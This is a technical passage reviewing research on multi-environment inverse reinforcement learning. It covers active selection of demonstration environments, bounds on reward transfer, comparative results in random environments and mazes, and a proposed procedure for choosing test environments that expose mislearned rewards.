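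This choice also helps transfer. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the estimate is reliable, the learned reward's shortfall in an environment is at most about that environment's information gain times the squared radius of the confidence region for θ. The environment with the highest gain is therefore the one where the current reward could do worst. In most of their experiments they use a variant, log det(I + H_k^(−1/2) H H_k^(−1/2)), which counts gains in all directions instead of only the largest. This variant reuses policies that the IRL method has already computed, whereas the regret rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues must train many additional policies in every round.

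### The warm-up and the irreducible bias

The Hessians depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. Villin and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up in which the learner cycles through all the environments. It then uses its estimate of θ to calculate the gains. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the shortfall under any dynamics T is

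d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g⊥(T) B²

Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the available environments together identify, d⋆ is a related number that allows for noise, and B limits the size of θ. The first term halves when the number of demonstrations doubles and doesn't grow with the number of environments on the list.

The second term is the irreducible bias. Its factor g⊥(T) is the curvature under T along directions that none of the available environments identifies. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce this bias, so the experimenter has to add a different environment to the list.

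The bound applies only if the warm-up condition holds within the first half of the rounds. With the settings of the published experiments (runs of 100 steps, an inverse temperature of 20 and one demonstration per round), the formula requires more than ten million rounds, but the experiments used only 100. The theory therefore motivates the selection rule but can't explain why it worked so quickly.

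Villin and colleagues call the warm-up conservative. On their most varied sets of environments, skipping it gave the best results. Using a third of the budget for it increased the shortfall by about 15%, and cycling for the whole experiment roughly tripled the shortfall.

### Results in random environments

Villin and colleagues compared methods on sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and used principal angles to control how much the environments in a set differed. They repeated the experiment 20 times. When the ten environments were equivalent, all methods, including imitation, performed alike because every environment gave the same information about the reward. As the sets became more diverse, methods that learned from a single environment stopped improving.

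In a uniformly diverse set, all pairs of environments are meant to differ by a similar amount, while in an arbitrarily diverse set, some environments are close to many others and some are isolated. The table gives each method's worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, under the 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations.

| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
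| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Selection by regret | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the set | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| BC | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Active selection barely improved on cycling in uniformly diverse sets of environments, where it chose each environment about equally often. In arbitrarily diverse sets, it reduced the shortfall by about a third. There it concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those from which rewards transferred well to the rest of the set.

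The uniformly diverse sets may have been less diverse than their name suggests. The search that built them aimed for a second principal angle of 45 degrees between environments, but the reported average is below 2. For the arbitrarily diverse sets, it aimed for 60 degrees and reached about 33.

BC did better than single-environment IRL in both kinds of set. Villin and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of the single-environment reward to the irreducible bias, but they don't explain why a copied policy should do better. A likely reason is that only the re-optimised policy acts on the undetermined parts of the reward. Suppose action A earns 1, action B earns 0, and both lead to the same state in the source. The expert takes A, and so does the copy. The demonstrations leave the reward in another state, Z, undetermined, and the learned reward sets it 5 too high. If B leads to Z in the target,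 the re-optimised policy takes B to reach Z and loses the reward of 1, but the copy still takes A.

The design of the experiment probably helped BC too. The true reward assigned a random value to every state-action pair, and these values stayed the same when the dynamics changed. An action with a high immediate reward in the source therefore had the same reward in the target, whatever state it led to. A copied policy would not have this advantage in a maze that rewards only reaching the goal.

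### When the expert demonstrates in an unsolvable maze

Villin and colleagues also generated sets of 100 mazes on a seven-by-seven grid, where the agent earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the shortfall that cycling reached with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60. These figures are for the mazes available for demonstrations, not for unseen ones.

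In about a third of the mazes, walls cut the agent off from every goal, and the active rule often chose these mazes. A soft-optimal expert that can't reach a goal moves at random if the space around the start is open. This shows that no reachable cell is better than any other, which rules out rewards that favour particular cells along the way.

Kleine Buening and colleagues wrote that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all". That is true if the expert has no choice of movement, but too strong for a soft-optimal expert with room to move. An expert that always took a single best action would reveal less, because it would have to break ties somehow, and its path could wrongly suggest a preference.

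The seven-by-five room shows why such a maze is still useless for testing a finished learner. Suppose every gap is closed. Under the true reward, every step has a penalty of 1, so a soft-optimal expert wanders. Under the faulty reward, the penalty is only 0.3 on the old path, so an expert would stay there. A demonstration can therefore distinguish the two rewards. But every finished policy gets the same score in the closed room. Even seeing the agent stay on the old path proves little, since that is as good as anything else under the true reward.

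### Ranking changes for a test

None of these papers uses its calculation to choose a test for a finished learner. The procedure below is an inference from their methods. It takes the idea of a worst-case search from Kleine Buening and colleagues and uses the true reward, which a test designer knows but the learner does not.

1. Find the best policy for the true reward in each candidate environment, and discard any environment where it can't complete the task.
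2. Calculate the regret of the frozen copy, and discard environments where it is close to zero.
3. List wrong rewards that explain the source demonstrations, such as the stored advantage or a reward for staying on the old path.
4. In each remaining environment, find the best policy for each wrong reward and calculate its regret under the true one.
5. Choose the environment in which the lowest of these regrets is highest.

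The calculation gives the following regrets for the four edits to the seven-by-five room. The edits that steps 1 and 2 would discard are included for comparison.

| Edit | Stored advantage | Old-path reward | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap moves to the right end | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| A second gap opens in the middle | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A new wall appears in the bottom right corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
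| The gap closes and no other opens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who looked only at the frozen copy's regret would move the gap and miss the old-path reward. The ranking selects the shortcut, which exposes both errors. The designer could also use both edits, since moving the gap makes the stored advantage much easier to detect.

The list in step 3 contains only errors that someone has thought of, but curvature can help find others. The designer can calculate g⊥ for each target, with the source as the only training environment. A high value means the best behaviour in the target depends on parts of the reward that the source demonstrations left undetermined, so a learner could fail there without having copied anything. Such an environment is valuable for a demonstration, but a fair test needs a target where g⊥ is low and the frozen copy's regret is high.

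The result depends on which rewards the learner can represent. If the reward may depend on the action, the stored advantage differs from the true reward only in directions that the source can't identify, so any target that separates them has a g⊥ above zero. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can rule out the stored advantage, and g⊥ may then be zero. The designer should therefore calculate g⊥ with the same features and restrictions as the learner's reward.

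Curvature describes only small errors around one reward, so it can't replace the regrets in step 4. It can also be misleading if calculated at the wrong reward. Villin and colleagues tried choosing all the environments in advance, with every reward weight set to zero. This worked almost as well as active selection in the random environments, but in the mazes it did worse than cycling. A designer who knows the true reward can avoid this problem by calculating the curvature at that reward.

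The guarantees and experiments of Villin and colleagues cover only finite lists of small environments and rewards that are linear in known features. Their random environments had 100 reward weights and their mazes 245, one for each combination of state and action. They suggest using the last hidden layer of a neural network as the features for larger problems, but haven't tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues did run their regret method on simulated robots, but without guarantees, and they found AIRL's reward estimates unstable.

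Computing time is another obstacle. Ranking 20 changes against four wrong rewards takes 100 optimal policies, because each change needs one policy for each wrong reward and one for the true reward. This is quick in a grid, but the ant needs at least 100 training runs, any of which may fail to find the best gait. For robots, a designer might use a sweep of frozen policies to narrow the list to two or three changes, then calculate regrets only for those.
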